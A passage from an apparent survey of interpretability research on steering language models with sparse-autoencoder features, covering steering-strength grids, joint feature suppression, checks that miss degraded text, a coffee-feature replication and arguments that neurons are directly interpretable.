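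The main limitation is that the tests used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, usually for search, and don't generate text. The tests can't show whether steering with the recurring features has the same effect across models. A model built to match texts by meaning may also keep little information about their style. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

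### One feature, two voices

Even within a single SAE, a feature may behave differently at different steering strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that researchers usually test a feature alone and at one typical strength, which is one cell in a much larger grid of possible tests. They varied the strength and compared single features with sets of features and with random directions.

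One feature in Qwen3-1.7B seemed to represent the disclaimers that chatbots give about being an AI. The researchers asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" while steering with this feature at strengths of up to 1,000 in either direction. For comparison, a typical activation at that layer has a length of about 1,600.

| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
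| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Turning up a disclaimer feature produced fewer disclaimers, when it should have produced more. At a strength of 500, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher and described itself as deep in introspection, but most of these answers soon became repetitive. Only 12 of 96 were free of repeated phrases and had a reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

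The result was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B. Turning a similar feature down to −200 cut the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%. The text was almost as varied as normal, and 89% of answers were intact. Voice is part of style, so this feature gives some control over a style that its label doesn't mention.

Nobody knows how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 features in Qwen most closely linked to this kind of introspective answer and found no other convincing case. But when steering was strong enough to change the model's register, the text was already too repetitive for a clean switch to be visible.

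### Suppressing three features at once

The same study found that suppressing several features together can do damage that suppressing each one alone does not. It tested three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When all three were suppressed at −500, the model often kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented words and codes, such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". An automatic check for such placeholders flagged 4 of 12 recipes.

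Suppressing three features also changes the activation more than suppressing one. To test whether the size of the change alone explained the damage, the researchers compared the three-feature suppression with other changes of about the same size on the same six prompts.

| Change to the activation | Answers with placeholders |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone, at twice the strength | 1 of 90 |
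| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

The kind of damage therefore depends on the direction of the push as well as its size. Random directions mostly left the task recognisable. Of the 40 soup recipes the researchers checked, 31 still had a proper structure and mentioned tomato or olive oil. The other sets of features did a different kind of harm. They made the model loop or break down in 8% to 54% of answers, compared with 4% for the original three.

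The joint effect is less certain in Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing three features caused more breakdowns than suppressing one at the same strength, but when the researchers suppressed the single feature more strongly, to match the size of the joint change, the difference was too small to be sure of. Some of the harm from combining features may come from the larger total change.

### Damage that common checks miss

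Automatic checks for broken text usually look for loops and very short answers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined one that flags an answer if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row or contains a long run of one character. A model can pass this check while repeating the same few phrases.

They therefore also measured the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. For example, "The soup is the soup" has three different words out of five, a ratio of 0.6. The table compares this ratio with the ratio for the same model's unsteered answers.

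| Steering | Flagged by the usual check | Variety of words, compared with unsteered | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, disclaimer feature at 500 | 0% | 46% | 12.5% |
| Qwen, three features together at 500 | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| Gemma, disclaimer feature at −200 | 0% | 98% | 89% |
| Llama, feature for describing AI abilities at 10 | 0% | 109% | 83% |

Perplexity, the usual check, doesn't separate the first two rows from the last two, and it can be misleading. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it scores well, while a real change of register is harder to predict and scores badly. Under the unsteered model, the contemplative answers had 6.8 times the log-perplexity of normal ones. Another feature's output was little more than single words separated by commas, yet its log-perplexity was only 1.3 times the normal level.

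This weakens some of the evidence that style steering leaves the rest of a text unchanged. Kialy and colleagues found that perplexity stayed stable while they steered formality, but stable perplexity doesn't rule out a shrinking vocabulary. Counting the distinct words in steered text would help detect this, if the count is compared with that of text already in the target style, since casual writing may use a smaller vocabulary anyway.

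### A replication with coffee

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the main findings of *Scaling Monosemanticity* with Llama 3.1 8B and the Llama Scope SAEs, and they reproduced the basic results. A coffee feature in layer 18 activated on mentions of coffee in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

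Some style features also worked. One labelled as hypothetical phrasing filled answers with "would" and "would have", even when the prompt was about photosynthesis. Another, for lists, turned a description of photosynthesis into a labelled list. A third produced sad stories from cheerful openings.

Other features were fragile in several ways:

- **Strength.** A feature for coffee's effects on health made the model choose coffee at a strength of 5 and tea at 6. At 8, its grammar began to fail.
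- **Layer.** Three features in different layers had the identical label "references to coffee" but fired on different words and steered differently. The one in layer 29 responded to the letters "coff", and suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin".
- **Context.** A feature labelled as being about drinks, particularly wine and coffee, didn't fire on the word "coffee" by itself, but it did fire on "cup of poison".

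Labels were also a poor way to choose between features within one layer. Layer 18 had five coffee features, and Ronge and colleagues picked ten terms to suit each label. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have responded most strongly to its own terms, but most did not.

Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers and had little influence in late ones, but Arad and colleagues found that features with high output scores were most common in the last third of the Gemma 2 models. The studies used different models, SAEs and measures, so a good layer for steering in one model may not be good in another. Kialy and colleagues could control informal register at both layers they tried.

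The replication consists of selected examples, usually with one short continuation at each setting, so it shows that these failures are easy to find but not how common they are. Some could also be due to chance. For example, the model answered baseball at baseline, soccer with a tennis feature at a strength of 1, and tennis at a strength of 2, but any small disturbance might have changed baseball to soccer.

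### Would neurons be more repeatable?

Some of these problems would disappear if neurons were clear enough to interpret directly, because neurons are part of the model and don't change with an SAE's seed or split when someone trains a larger SAE. In the Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that neurons are clear enough and that researchers adopted SAEs partly because they had misread the evidence for superposition.

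The early evidence came from InceptionV1, a model that classifies images. Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they took this as a way of storing the car for later use. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and knows of no second published example with the right form. According to the essay, the unreadable neurons in the model's last layer had a more ordinary cause, the model's architecture. Improving the architecture, without changing the size of the model or its training data, made 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret.

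Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then comes to detect related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think these triggers were unrelated. In early audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

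Tigges and colleagues tested whether short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could predict their behaviour. Given a description, a language model distinguished passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. They also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with values simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired this way.

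Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one function and on how many weak activations to include. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a description as broad as "legal language" would rule most of it out. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions. Their descriptions work best for strong activations, but a tone faintly present throughout an answer might depend on weaker ones.

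The argument also doesn't refute superposition in general. The small networks that Elhage and colleagues studied store more features than they have dimensions, regardless of what happened in InceptionV1. Even if each neuron has one clear function, a style could still be spread over many neurons, as the Arabic dialects seemed to be.
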